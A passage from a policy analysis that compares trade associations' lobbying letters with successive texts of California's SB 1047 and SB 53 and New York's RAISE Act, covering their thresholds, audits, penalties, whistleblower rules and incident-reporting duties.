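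The most serious part of the objection concerned models that other people had fine-tuned, meaning trained further on new data. Under the June version, the original developer remained responsible for such a model unless whoever fine-tuned it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, in which case responsibility passed to them. That threshold was nearly a third of the amount that made a model covered.

Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that any developer could guarantee a model's safety across such a wide range. They cited OpenAI's advice that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or about 200,000 tokens (fragments of text). According to leaked and possibly unreliable figures, GPT-4's original training used 13 trillion tokens. Someone other than the developer could therefore change a model's behaviour for a tiny fraction of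 what it cost to build.

The final text addressed this only in part. In June the bill still required the safety protocol to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk, and by August it required reasonable care. The final definition of a derivative covered a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this definition excluded most cheap modifications, though that may have been a drafting mistake. The developer's testing procedure still had to address the risks of later modifications.

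A company that published its model's weights therefore had some reason to worry about what others might do with them, but less reason to worry about shutdown. By June the bill required a shutdown capability only for models the developer controlled, and the Assembly staff stressed that a downloaded model would contain no "immutable kill switch".

The coalition also overstated the range of harms the bill covered. It told legislators and Newsom that "critical harms" included automated phishing campaigns. It did not mention that a phishing campaign would have counted only if it led to mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage or something comparably grave, and met the bill's other conditions.

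### Size as a measure of risk

The coalition argued throughout that the amount of computing used to train a model is a poor measure of its danger. A threshold based on size can miss a small model built for malicious purposes and burden the developer of a large, harmless one.

Wiener replied in the April analysis that a model's average performance is predictably related to the computing used to train it, although its performance on any one task is less predictable. The largest models so far had probably used about 10^25 operations, and safety tests on them had shown warning signs but no hazardous capabilities. He therefore considered 10^26 a sensible point at which to start testing, without claiming that every model above it was dangerous.

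This answers half of the objection well. If the threshold only decides who has to test, including some harmless models costs their developers money but does not ban the models. The answer does not address dangerous models below the threshold. The Assembly staff thought it "not unthinkable" that a model trained with 10^25 operations would one day be capable of a critical harm, and equally possible that models trained with 10^26 would turn out to be harmless.

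The coalition's two complaints about the threshold were hard to satisfy together. The February text also covered models whose performance on common benchmarks was similar to that of a model above the threshold. The coalition attacked this attempt to regulate by capability as too vague for developers to know whether they were covered, and the Senate Judiciary staff agreed that it lacked clarity. Wiener removed the provision and added the $100 million cost test. In August, the coalition complained that the bill regulated models by computing power and cost "rather than capability".

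Both criticisms may be fair, because capability is hard to define in advance and size is only a rough substitute for it. But the coalition did not propose its own measure in any of these documents.

The committee responded by letting a state agency adjust the computing threshold from 2027, while only the legislature could change the $100 million figure. Wiener also used the cost test to answer the claim that the bill would hurt small companies. He said only "a very small handful" of developers would have any duties and most start-ups would have none.

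Chamber of Progress and the other signatories of the August letter also objected to the cost test. They argued that nobody could work out the "average market price" of computing because large cloud customers get individual prices and discounts. The signatories knew the cloud business and the objection was practical, but the problem would probably have had a limited effect. The bill relied on the developer's reasonable assessment of the cost, and the uncertainty mattered only for models near the cost threshold.

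### Customer checks and the risk to US clouds

In August and September the coalition claimed that the duties on cluster operators would violate customers' privacy and security, creating a "significant risk that customers will move away from US-based cloud providers". It did not name a customer that had threatened to leave or estimate how much business was at stake.

The duties would have affected few customers, because they applied only when a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, which meant a project costing more than $100 million. A supplier would normally collect most of the required information before accepting an order of that size. A customer that objected to giving it would have had to find and move its work to a foreign provider that had similar capacity and asked fewer questions.

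Wiener said the purpose was to help prevent dangerous misuse of AI by "malicious actors and geopolitical adversaries". Some customers who left because of the checks might have been the ones he wanted to keep out, but legitimate foreign companies could also have had good reasons to hesitate. The Attorney General could ask for the operator's records, and the operator had to be able to shut down customers' models. A bank or a foreign government agency might well have preferred a provider without that shutdown power, even if it was doing nothing wrong.

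In its August alert and its veto request, the coalition quoted outdated wording that made operators predict whether a customer "intends to utilize the computing cluster to deploy a covered model". That phrase was in the February text. By the June hearing, operators instead had to assess whether the customer intended to *train* a covered model. That question is narrower and easier to answer, because training on this scale needs a huge amount of computing in one place.

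The final text also let operators accept a company's contact details instead of information identifying a particular person. This addressed much of the complaint that operators would have to collect personal data, but the coalition still repeated it.

Two of its earlier objections were stronger. In March it asked who "operates" a cluster when one company owns the machines, another supplies the software that runs them and a third rents part of the capacity. The final text did not resolve this. In May it pointed out that federal agencies were already working on customer checks for frontier models, so a cloud company might face two similar sets of rules. That is a reasonable complaint about cost, but it weakens the claim that customers would leave, because if federal checks were coming anyway, the state's version would have given customers little extra reason to go abroad.

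### The veto and the letters

The bill passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the reference article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. In May, when the bill was stricter in several ways, the Senate had passed it by 32 to 1, so opposition among senators grew even as Wiener made concessions.

Newsom's main reason for the veto was that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost rather than their use, which closely matches the coalition's arguments. Like the coalition, he warned that smaller models might prove just as dangerous as the ones the bill covered. The March letter made a similar point about use, objecting that Wiener was regulating the technology instead of its "high-risk applications".

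Newsom disagreed with the associations on other points. Chamber of Progress and its co-signatories had dismissed the harms as "theoretical", and repeated this in Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024). Newsom wrote that California could not "wait for a major catastrophe" before acting, a passage that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *CalCompute* (2025) reprints. He called for "severe consequences for bad actors" and wanted rules based on an empirical study of how AI systems were developing. The associations wanted to leave regulation to the federal government, but he wrote that a California-only approach might well be justified.

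He did not address the claims about automatic liability or about customers leaving American clouds. He mentioned the companies that supply computing power only when describing what the bill covered, and he did not say whether the cloud companies' particular concerns had persuaded him.

The coalition made the argument about size six months before the veto, earlier than most of the bill's prominent critics, and may have helped spread it. But by September many others were urging Newsom to reject the bill. Eight members of California's delegation in Congress had written to him, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, had called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna had also raised concerns, as had venture capitalists, academics such as the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, and developers including OpenAI and Meta. Newsom could have taken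 the argument from any of them. Experts were divided, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, supported the bill.

Governor Newsom may not have needed persuading. In their veto request, the associations quoted his own warning, at a symposium in Berkeley earlier that year, against over-regulating and chasing "a shiny object". They knew his views and wrote to suit them, so some of the similarity between their letters and his veto message probably came from him. The associations credited California with 35 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and Newsom gave the number as 32, which suggests they used separate sources.

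Newsom also does not seem to have objected to a size threshold in itself. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. That bill did not impose duties on cloud operators, ban the release of dangerous models or require audits, so he may have been willing to accept a crude threshold when it triggered fewer requirements.

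## SB 53: opposition with conditions

In 2024 the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) and its allies, including CCIA and TechNet, told legislators that nothing could fix SB 1047. In 2025 these three groups took a milder position, "oppose unless amended", on its successor, SB 53, and told Senator Wiener what changes they wanted. Legislators then narrowed the bill considerably. Several of the changes closely follow requests from associations, but others match nothing in their letters. On the right to correct a violation before paying a fine, the industry ended up with less than it had in July.

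### A price for dropping opposition

A group that takes an "oppose unless amended" position, unlike one that simply opposes a bill, states which changes would end its opposition. The bill's author then has a reason to keep negotiating with the group, because making those changes could remove an opponent before the final votes. The group also avoids looking hostile to the bill's purpose. It has no obligation to drop its opposition once it gets the changes, although legislators would probably stop bargaining with a group that never did.

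CalChamber does sometimes stand down. CalChamber's *Alert* (2026) reports that it went neutral on another bill after legislators eased the oversight and liability provisions.

Outright opponents of a bill also bargain over its terms. In August 2025, CCIA and its co-signatories thanked legislators for improving a bill on AI and children but still registered as "oppose" (*AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan) Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids*, 2025). The same month, CalChamber's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Systems* (2025) opposed a bill on automated decisions outright. CalChamber's milder position on SB 53 was therefore a choice about that bill, not a general change in its view of regulating AI.

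### Who stood where

In July 2025 Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, which represents employers in the region, opposed SB 53 outright. CalChamber, CCIA, TechNet and the Insights Association, a market research body, registered as "oppose unless amended".

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the staff analysis for the 11 September hearing, lists three more outright opponents: BSA (misnamed "Business Software Association"), the Consumer Technology Association, and a Los Angeles business federation. The four conditional opponents had not changed. Anthropic was among the bill's supporters.

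In 2025 Amazon paid CCIA, TechNet and CalChamber, which opposed SB 53 conditionally, and Chamber of Progress, which opposed it outright. Microsoft's clearest link was to BSA.

Some of the positions may have been out of date by September. BSA wrote its letter on 21 August, before the last two rounds of amendments. Chamber of Progress objected to a "$100,000,000 compute cost threshold", but the threshold in the 8 July text was measured in computing operations, with no cost test. Staff were still reprinting that objection in September.

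### How the text changed

When the Senate passed SB 53 in May, the bill dealt mainly with whistleblowers and CalCompute, the planned public computing cluster. On 8 July Wiener added what became the core of the law. Any developer that had used more than 10^26 operations to train a model would have to publish safety protocols, release a transparency report for each new model, and report serious incidents. The amendments did not require audits and left the size of the fines blank.

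A week later the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made the bill stricter in most respects. Its staff analysis for the hearing on 16 July, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), sets out the amendments. They added yearly outside audits from 2030, fines of up to $10 million and a duty to report imminent dangers within 24 hours. They also lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. To spare start-ups, the committee limited the bill to developers with revenue above $100 million.

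The legislature narrowed SB 53 in two steps. Bloomberg Government's *Sacramento's To-Do List Before Sept. 12* (2025) reported that the Assembly Appropriations Committee had narrowed the bill at the end of August. The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a floor analysis, covers the resulting version of 2 September. By then the revenue threshold was $500 million, and the description of the bill no longer mentioned audits. The bill still gave contractors whistleblower protection and let the Attorney General change the definition of a large developer. The floor amendments of 5 September removed both provisions. LegiScan records no later amendments, so the committee's September analysis describes the text that Newsom signed.

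The floor analysis calls for some caution because its summary includes a duty on operators of computing clusters to collect information about customers, which does not appear in its list of provisions. That line looks like a remnant of SB 1047.

The starting point also affects how large the retreat looks. Removing audits was a concession compared with the 17 July version, but it returned the bill to Wiener's 8 July position. The same is true of the $10 million fine, which the committee had added only after the first letters arrived.

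### What the CalChamber coalition asked for

The committee's July analysis quotes a long, undated letter from CalChamber and other technology associations. This is almost certainly the 12 July letter that CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet mentioned in September, because it responds to the 8 July amendments and contains the complaint about reporting deadlines that they said they had made in that letter.

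Much of the letter was about definitions. The July text used three overlapping terms: "catastrophic risk", "critical safety incident" and "dangerous capability". Dangerous capabilities included the ability to "assist in a cyberattack", which the coalition pointed out existing software already has. The coalition wanted the bill to cover only the risks that advanced models add to those of older tools such as search engines. Newsom's working group had recommended this approach, which it called "marginal risk".

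The coalition also listed things that a more focused bill would leave out:

- blackmail;
- theft by deception;
- "federation operation", presumably a slip for federal operations;
- publicly available data;
- harm to which the model did not materially contribute;
- cyber threats.

It objected strongly to the Attorney General's power to decide who the law covered. It suggested instead a yearly review by a legislative committee, or relying on national or international benchmarks once they existed.

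The coalition was also worried about publishing safety measures "in specific detail", which it compared to a bank putting the locations of its security cameras online. The comparison was unfair, because the bill already let developers redact whatever they needed to protect their cybersecurity, as long as they described and justified the redactions. The coalition's practical request was more modest than its comparison, as it wanted developers to be able to use the model cards that many already publish with new models, with a high-level summary of their safety tests.

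On whistleblowers, the coalition objected to defining contractors as "employees", because this could cause confusion about their legal status elsewhere. It suggested that Wiener instead use a new term, "covered person", that would include both employees and contractors, so contractors would still be protected.

One heading in the letter refers to "areas of competing viewpoints in industry" and warns legislators against giving some companies a competitive advantage, so the members evidently disagreed about parts of the bill. One likely point of disagreement was who should be responsible for modified models, which could divide companies that train models from those that adapt them. The letter supports the companies that train models, arguing that the original developer should not be liable for other people's changes.

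In September the three associations thanked Wiener for "meaningful improvements" but kept their position. Some of their objections were new, including a complaint that large developers would have to send the state a summary every three months of the risks from internal use of their models. The associations overlooked a clause that let a developer propose another reasonable schedule.

The associations had also become more hostile to the whistleblower provisions, even after getting a concession. Legislators had removed contractors from the provisions, but the associations now argued that existing law already protected workers who reported AI risks and that the bill should not create special rules for one industry. The working group had found that a company can endanger the public and break its own safety policy without breaking any existing law. An employee who reports such conduct might have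 no protection under laws that cover only reports of illegal acts.

### BSA's objections

BSA wrote to the Assembly Appropriations Committee eight days before the committee voted on the bill. BSA's letter, *Senate Bill 53* (2025), supported the aim of safe development but called the bill "extremely prescriptive". That was true of the paperwork, since a safety protocol had to cover ten topics, but less true of safety, because developers could choose their own tests, risk thresholds and safeguards.

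BSA's most developed argument was against audits. It wrote that companies had no established way to choose a competent AI auditor, that auditors had no common standards to apply, and that an audit could expose trade secrets or personal data. BSA preferred internal assessments and measures from the AI Risk Management Framework of the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

Committee staff had anticipated the first objection in July. They delayed audits until 2030 to give the market time to develop, and argued that a legal requirement would create demand. They compared companies assessing themselves to students grading their own exams. The audits would also have been narrower than BSA's letter suggests. An auditor would have checked whether a developer had substantially followed its own protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough to determine that, but would not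 have had to certify that a model was safe.

That kind of audit still requires expertise, and without common standards it could become a formality. But the four-year delay was a reasonable answer to a shortage of auditors. BSA's complaint about confidentiality was partly right. The auditor had to send the Attorney General a high-level summary, and BSA wrote that the bill offered "no protection" for trade secrets in that summary. The July amendments exempted these summaries from public-records requests, though the Attorney General could share them with other parts of government.

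BSA also objected to the definition of a critical safety incident, which included any unauthorised access to model weights. It gave the example of an employee who gains access through a clerical error and changes nothing. The developer would have had to report this to the Attorney General, wasting both sides' time.

It was also unhappy with the 15-day deadline because companies might not know whether the 15 days began when they suspected an incident or when they confirmed it.

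### Requests and results

The table compares the associations' requests with the 17 July version of SB 53 and the final text. "Coalition" means CalChamber and the associations that wrote with it.

| Provision | Request | Text of 17 July | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | BSA: too early to require them | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Revenue threshold | Nobody asked to raise it; the coalition opposed judging developers by size | $100 million | $500 million, with lighter duties below it |
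| Maximum penalty | Nobody asked to lower it from $10 million | $10 million | $1 million |
| Contractors as whistleblowers | Coalition: protect them, but not as "employees" | Protected | Not protected |
| Theft of model weights or unauthorised access | BSA: harmless access should not count | Always reportable | Reportable only if death or injury follows |
| Power to redefine who is covered | Coalition: not the Attorney General alone | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
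| Exclusions from "catastrophic risk" | Coalition: the six listed above | None listed | Public information, lawful federal activity, and some harm to which the model did not materially contribute |
| Transparency reports | Coalition: accept model cards and summaries | Detailed results and reasoning | Summaries, which can be in a model card |
| False statements | Coalition: ban only intentional or reckless ones | All materially false or misleading statements | Exception for reasonable statements in good faith |
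| Incident deadline | Coalition and BSA: more flexibility | 15 days | 15 days, but developers can amend reports later |
| Right to cure | Coalition: at least 60 days | 30 days for a first minor violation | None |
| Models that others modify | Coalition: exempt the original developer | No general exemption | No general exemption |

"Nobody" means that the coalition, BSA and Chamber of Progress did not ask for these changes in the letters quoted or discussed here. Other groups may have asked for them, and companies may have done so in private meetings.

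A right to cure lets a company fix a violation within a set time and avoid the penalty. The coalition asked for 60 days in July and again in September. In between, the committee offered 30 days for a first violation that was unintentional and harmless, such as publishing a report late. Legislators dropped that offer when they replaced the graded penalties with a single maximum.

The final text lowered the overall maximum fine but raised the limit for minor violations. Under the July text, an unintentional, harmless violation could cost at most $10,000, and the $10 million maximum applied only to a developer that had knowingly created a serious risk more than once. Under the final text, any violation by a large frontier developer can cost up to $1 million, depending on its severity, as the California Legislature's later analysis confirms. A court should set a much smaller fine for a late document,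 but the legal limit for one rose a hundredfold, so the coalition had some reason to complain in September about a $1 million fine for a "possible paperwork error".

The bill's penalties for the worst conduct became much weaker. The maximum fine is $1 million, which is only 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue. It would be negligible for Amazon or Microsoft, although a public finding that a company had broken its own safety framework might harm it more than the fine.

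The change on model weights also went well beyond the problem that BSA had described. Under this provision, a developer doesn't have to report even a deliberate theft unless it results in death or injury. Legislators could have exempted only accidental access in which nobody copied or changed anything. The harm from a theft might come months later, in another country, and the developer might never be able to connect the two. A company's framework must still cover how it protects unreleased weights, and the company can be fined for not following it. But if that protection fails, the state may not find out right away, when a warning would be most useful.

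### Whether the requests caused the changes

A claim that an association influenced SB 53 can mean that it asked for a change, that legislators made the change, or that they made it *because* the association asked. The letters show what the association asked for, and a comparison of the texts shows what legislators changed. There is much less evidence of why they changed it.

The September analysis attributes the narrowing to "opposition concerns" without crediting particular groups. This is strong evidence that opponents collectively had influence, since the staff of the committee handling the bill wrote the analysis and had no obvious reason to invent the explanation. But some of the changes they list, such as overriding local rules on frontier models, match none of the requests in these letters.

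The evidence for the coalition's influence is strongest in the definition of catastrophic risk. The coalition suggested excluding public information, federal operations and immaterial contributions, and all three became exclusions. The exclusion for immaterial contributions added little, because the July definition already required a model to "materially contribute" to the harm. The one for public information follows from the working group's idea of marginal risk, which Wiener might have applied without prompting. The exclusion for lawful federal activity is harder to explain that way, so it is probably the best sign that somebody acted on the letter or on the same request from another source. Legislators did not accept the whole list, and cyberattacks, extortion and theft by false pretence remained in the definition, though only where a model acts without meaningful human oversight.

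The change to the Attorney General's power also closely matches what the coalition asked for. The coalition wanted the legislature to keep control of who was covered, and the final text gives the Department of Technology only an advisory role. Cost is another possible explanation for the change. According to the California Legislature's floor analysis, the state's Department of Justice, which the Attorney General runs, expected to need about $2 million a year and eight new staff for its work under the bill and said it could not absorb the expense. But that estimate covered all of its duties under the bill, and writing an occasional regulation was probably a small part of them.

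On audits, the timing is consistent with BSA having had influence. BSA wrote on 21 August, the committee voted on 29 August, and the requirement was apparently gone by 2 September. But people had already raised concerns about the immature auditing market in comments on the working group's draft in March and in debates on three other California bills. BSA may have reinforced an argument that legislators already knew well.

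The coalition had proposed a way to protect contractors outside the definition of "employee", but legislators removed them altogether. Staff noted that the law would therefore not protect outside testers or auditors. Legislators may have found deletion easier than writing a new definition, or another opponent may have asked for it. The letter shows that the coalition disliked the original wording, but it is weak evidence that the coalition wanted contractors removed.

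Of the changes in this study, the higher revenue threshold is the hardest to attribute to the associations. They did not ask for it in any of the letters, and the coalition opposed using revenue as a criterion at all. The change benefited developers with revenue between $100 million and $500 million. It did not help Amazon, Microsoft or Google, whose revenues are far above both figures.

The changes may also have come from Governor Newsom's administration. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, and Wiener needed his signature on SB 53. If the governor's staff asked for a change that an association also wanted, the public documents would not show whether the association had persuaded the staff or they had reached that view independently.

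The associations' pressure probably made SB 53 narrower, and the coalition probably influenced some of the definitions. The evidence doesn't support crediting the associations with every change. It also gives little reason to think that conditional opposition worked better than outright opposition. BSA never offered terms for dropping its opposition, but the final text addressed its two most specific complaints.

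### Model risk or company size

The CalChamber coalition's first request in both letters was that SB 53 apply based on a model's risk rather than its developer's size. It argued that a small company could build a dangerous model and escape the law, while a large company with a safe one would have to comply. It cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example of a smaller company with powerful models.

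The working group gave it good support. In its report, the group called thresholds based on a developer's general characteristics "generally undesirable", mentioned DeepSeek, and warned that such thresholds might catch large companies from other industries that were only experimenting with AI. That last danger hardly applies to SB 53, because the bill's threshold also requires a company to train a model with more than 10^26 operations.

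This objection is hard to reconcile with other associations' arguments. Chamber of Progress told legislators that SB 53's safety protocols would heavily burden "startups and smaller companies". In 2024 the US Chamber of Commerce had opposed SB 1047 partly on behalf of small businesses. The CalChamber coalition's request would have imposed duties on some of the small companies that other opponents wanted to protect from them.

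The number of companies affected depends on what "model risk" means in practice. If legislators had kept the computing threshold but dropped the revenue test, the change would probably have affected few companies, since Wiener said that those training on this scale were spending hundreds of millions of dollars. The most important would probably be a start-up with rich investors and hardly any sales, which could afford to train a frontier model but would not count as large. The coalition was right to point out this gap in the law.

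Replacing the computing threshold with a test of dangerous capabilities would affect many more developers, because even small ones would have to test their models to find out whether the law applied, though it usually wouldn't. Developers know how much computing they plan to use before they start training, but they often don't know what the model will be able to do. The coalition had itself called a capability test in SB 1047 too vague to follow. In 2025 it suggested relying on future benchmarks, which was more constructive than its position the year before but didn't give legislators a rule they could use immediately.

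DeepSeek is not a very good example for the first option, because the computing threshold would exclude any model it trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, whatever the company's revenue. Only a broader capability test would bring such a model within the law.

The amendments of 5 September partly addressed this. Under the final text, a developer that passes the computing threshold must publish a short transparency report and report critical incidents even if its revenue is low, and its employees have whistleblower protection. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, describes the law as applying to all frontier developers, with some additional duties for large ones. The coalition nevertheless told Wiener that the amended bill covered frontier models "only if" their developers had at least $500 million in revenue. That was true of the safety frameworks and the civil penalty, but not of the bill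 as a whole.

The coalition's motives are uncertain. Large companies would benefit if smaller competitors had to follow the same rules. A broader bill would also have been harder to pass, because Wiener could no longer have promised that it would spare start-ups. But the coalition had criticised size thresholds since 2024, and independent experts had come to share part of its view, so it may have believed its own argument.

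The Department of Technology must report by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, on whether SB 53's definitions need to change, and it may recommend criteria based on a model's capabilities. It must first consult industry representatives, academics and open-source developers, which gives the associations another opportunity to make their case.

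## The RAISE Act: veto requests and changes after passage

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a stricter bill than SB 53, in June 2025, but its sponsors lost much of it in December in talks with Governor Kathy Hochul. Several associations with links to Amazon or Microsoft had opposed the bill. Venture capital investors had also campaigned against it, more visibly than the associations, and had spent more. Hochul replaced the bill with text that some of the same associations had opposed in California.

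### The bill that passed

Assemblymember Alex Bores said he was responding to companies' failure to honor the spirit of their 2023 commitments to the White House, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. He complained that they were skipping safety checks and releasing models without public safety reports. His bill would have made parts of those commitments binding.

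The bill's duties applied to any developer that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models, according to the law firm Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). The bill also covered models made from a frontier model by "knowledge distillation", if the computing cost more than $5 million. Distillation uses a large model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar abilities.

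Before releasing a frontier model, a large developer had to:

- write a safety and security protocol, publish it with redactions, and send it to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division;
- record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them;
- put safeguards in place against an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

The bill banned developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage, caused by a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by a model committing certain crimes with no meaningful human intervention. Amazon and Microsoft had promised a similar limit on releases at Seoul for extreme cases, but they chose their own thresholds and faced no penalty for breaking the promise.

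Developers also had to report a safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning enough to reasonably believe one had happened. The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Accounts differ on whether the bill as passed also required yearly outside audits and protected employees who reported dangers. Cooley describes both as part of the original Act, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) also lists the audits. Both provisions were in the 3 June version. But Hunton's list of duties in the final version, printed on 9 June, includes neither, and Transformer didn't mention audits when it compared the bill with SB 53 that October. The legislature probably dropped both provisions in the last days before the vote.

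### The May letter

On 12 May 2025, a month before the vote, a group of organisations wrote to the four party leaders in the legislature. Five trade associations signed the letter, R Street Institute's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025): Chamber of Progress, SIIA, BSA, CCIA and NetChoice. Engine, which represents start-ups, also signed, as did the think tanks R Street and TechFreedom. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute signed in a personal capacity.

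BSA had Microsoft and OpenAI as members in 2025, and Amazon paid the other four associations that year. The letter is therefore linked to both Amazon and Microsoft, whereas on SB 53 BSA wrote separately from the groups Amazon funded. The signatures don't show that either company saw a draft.

TechNet did not sign, and it doesn't appear to have taken a public position on the RAISE Act. It had an office in Albany by 2021, so it may have lobbied in private. Amazon and Google both held senior seats at TechNet, so a public position would have been some of the better evidence of what those two companies wanted.

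The signatories' main complaint was that the bill set requirements developers had to meet before releasing a model, "potentially" including "affirmative approval" to introduce or significantly update one. The Senate's text of 27 March, the version then in print, did not require approval. A developer had to send the Attorney General a redacted protocol and show the full version on request, but it didn't have to wait for a reply. It judged for itself whether the risk was unreasonable. The Attorney General could try to stop a release only by suing for an injunction.

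The bill did require annual independent audits, as the signatories said. But an auditor would have checked whether the developer was complying with the law, and no release depended on the result, so it was misleading to present audits as a condition of release.

They were also right that fines depended on computing costs. The maximum fine was 5 per cent of what a developer had spent on computing to train its frontier models, rising to 15 per cent for later violations. Their claim that fines also depended on "personnel headcount" was wrong. The bill set a penalty of up to $10,000 for each employee a developer had retaliated against, paid to that employee.

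The signatories compared the bill's approach to liability to holding a carmaker responsible for every accident on the road. They left out a clause that excluded harm caused by another person unless the developer had made it "substantially easier or more likely". The Attorney General could also seek penalties only for breaches of the Act's duties, not damages for any resulting harm. A developer would still have had to test for misuse, which is difficult for a general-purpose model, but that is a much smaller burden than the comparison implies.

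Their objection to the bill's reach was stronger. The March text did not require a model to have any connection to New York, so it could in theory have applied to a developer with no business there. They also complained that the bill exempted Empire AI, a public-private research partnership. The Senate text didn't name Empire AI, but its exemption for universities doing academic research would probably have covered much of the partnership's work.

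### Changes before the vote

Open States, a site that tracks state legislation, lists new versions of the bill dated 3 and 9 June. In the 3 June version, which the New York State Senate published, legislators dealt with two of the letter's objections. They replaced the percentage fines with the fixed maximums of $10 million and $30 million and limited the bill to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". If they removed the audits on 9 June, they dealt with a third objection then.

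The change to the fines favoured the largest developers. The new maximums equal 5 and 15 per cent of $200 million, so they lowered the maximum fines for developers that had spent more than that on training and raised them for those that had spent less. For a developer that had spent $1 billion, the maximum for a first violation fell from $50 million to $10 million. The limit on the bill's reach probably mattered less, because a model that New Yorkers use over the internet arguably operates "in part" in the state.

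A smaller edit addressed an objection that Chamber of Progress and its allies had raised in 2024 to the use of the "average market price" of computing in California's SB 1047. The March text of the RAISE Act also relied on average market prices, but the 3 June version referred to average *published* prices.

The associations may have had some influence on these changes, but they weren't the only ones commenting. Bores told Transformer that he had given the leading AI companies two drafts before introducing the bill and that some groups had offered "very substantive engagement". Any of them could have raised the same points.

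### Requests for a veto

Both houses passed the bill on 12 June. Five days later, CCIA and NetChoice asked Hochul to veto it.

CCIA (2025) focused on liability, arguing that developers would be responsible for uses they couldn't control and would lose the "standard safeguards" they rely on to manage that risk. It was probably referring to a clause in the March and 3 June versions that voided contract terms shifting a developer's liability under the Act to its customers. CCIA thought this would hurt open models most, because their developers cannot supervise every user.

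The complaint was more specific than those in the May letter, and companies do use contracts to divide risks with customers. But the clause covered only liability "arising from a violation of this article", so a developer that had met its duties under the Act would have had no such liability to pass on.

Hedger (2025), in *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, set out NetChoice's case. He warned of a patchwork of state laws, blamed malicious users rather than developers for misuse, and predicted that uncertainty would slow innovation. He also argued that some of the bill's terms were too vague, and that developers couldn't know what "unreasonable risk" meant. This was the closest either group came to addressing the ban on releasing models that posed such a risk, and neither argued that companies should be free to release them.

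Hedger's last argument was that making AI companies describe how they would reduce critical harm raised a constitutional problem. In 2024, a federal appeals court had found that California compelled speech when it required businesses to give opinions on the possible harms of their websites. That court's decisions don't bind courts in New York. Hedger's argument would also apply to California's SB 53 and to almost any law that makes companies publish risk assessments, so copying SB 53 didn't address it.

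Chamber of Progress also wrote to Hochul, complaining that the bill lacked a clear rationale and "any demonstrated urgency". Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta and which Amazon paid in 2025, was gentler in public. In a statement on 18 June, Tech:NYC (2025) called the RAISE Act and several other bills "well-intentioned" but warned of heavy burdens on start-ups and obstacles to using AI in finance, advertising and medicine. Those warnings may have been true of the other bills, but they described the RAISE Act poorly, since it applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million on training.

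None of these groups could have asked Hochul in June to copy SB 53's safety rules, because Senator Wiener did not add them to his bill until 8 July. CCIA and NetChoice asked Hochul to veto the RAISE Act, but she did not.

### Why the months after passage mattered

Hochul has made her signature depend on chapter amendments more often than any of her predecessors, changing about one in seven of the bills she receives, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* (2025). The legislature has no legal obligation to pass the agreed changes once the governor has signed, but it has not yet broken such a deal.

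The process amounts to a second negotiation with fewer participants. Before passage, groups send letters to legislators, who amend printed versions of the bill that outsiders can compare. San Francisco Public Press (2026) reports that 73 of the 79 letters to legislators supported the RAISE Act. After passage, the governor's office negotiates with legislative leaders and the sponsors over drafts that the public doesn't normally see. An association can still make its case to the governor's staff, but outsiders can't check its requests against successive published texts.

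The governor also has the stronger position. Sponsors who reject her terms risk a veto, which could cost them the whole bill.

### Hochul's draft and the final law

The bill formally reached Hochul on 9 December. That week she sent legislators a draft that crossed out the original text and replaced it with a nearly word-for-word copy of SB 53, according to people who had seen it and were cited in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*. A person familiar with the talks said the draft no longer banned the release of unreasonably risky models or required detailed safety measures to reasonably reduce the risk of harm. It also left out requirements that would have applied to future models from foreign developers such as DeepSeek.

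Hochul treated the draft as her best offer, but the sponsors refused it, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Legislative leaders then won some changes, and she signed the Act on 19 December. The table compares the bill as passed, SB 53 and the amended Act that Hochul signed in March 2026. Her draft followed SB 53 closely, so the SB 53 column also shows roughly where the December talks began.

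| Provision | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Same as SB 53 |
| Release of dangerous models | Banned if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable | No ban | No ban |
| Distilled models | Covered if computing cost over $5 million | No separate coverage | No separate coverage |
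| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it showed an increased risk of critical harm | Reportable only if death or injury follows | Same as SB 53 |
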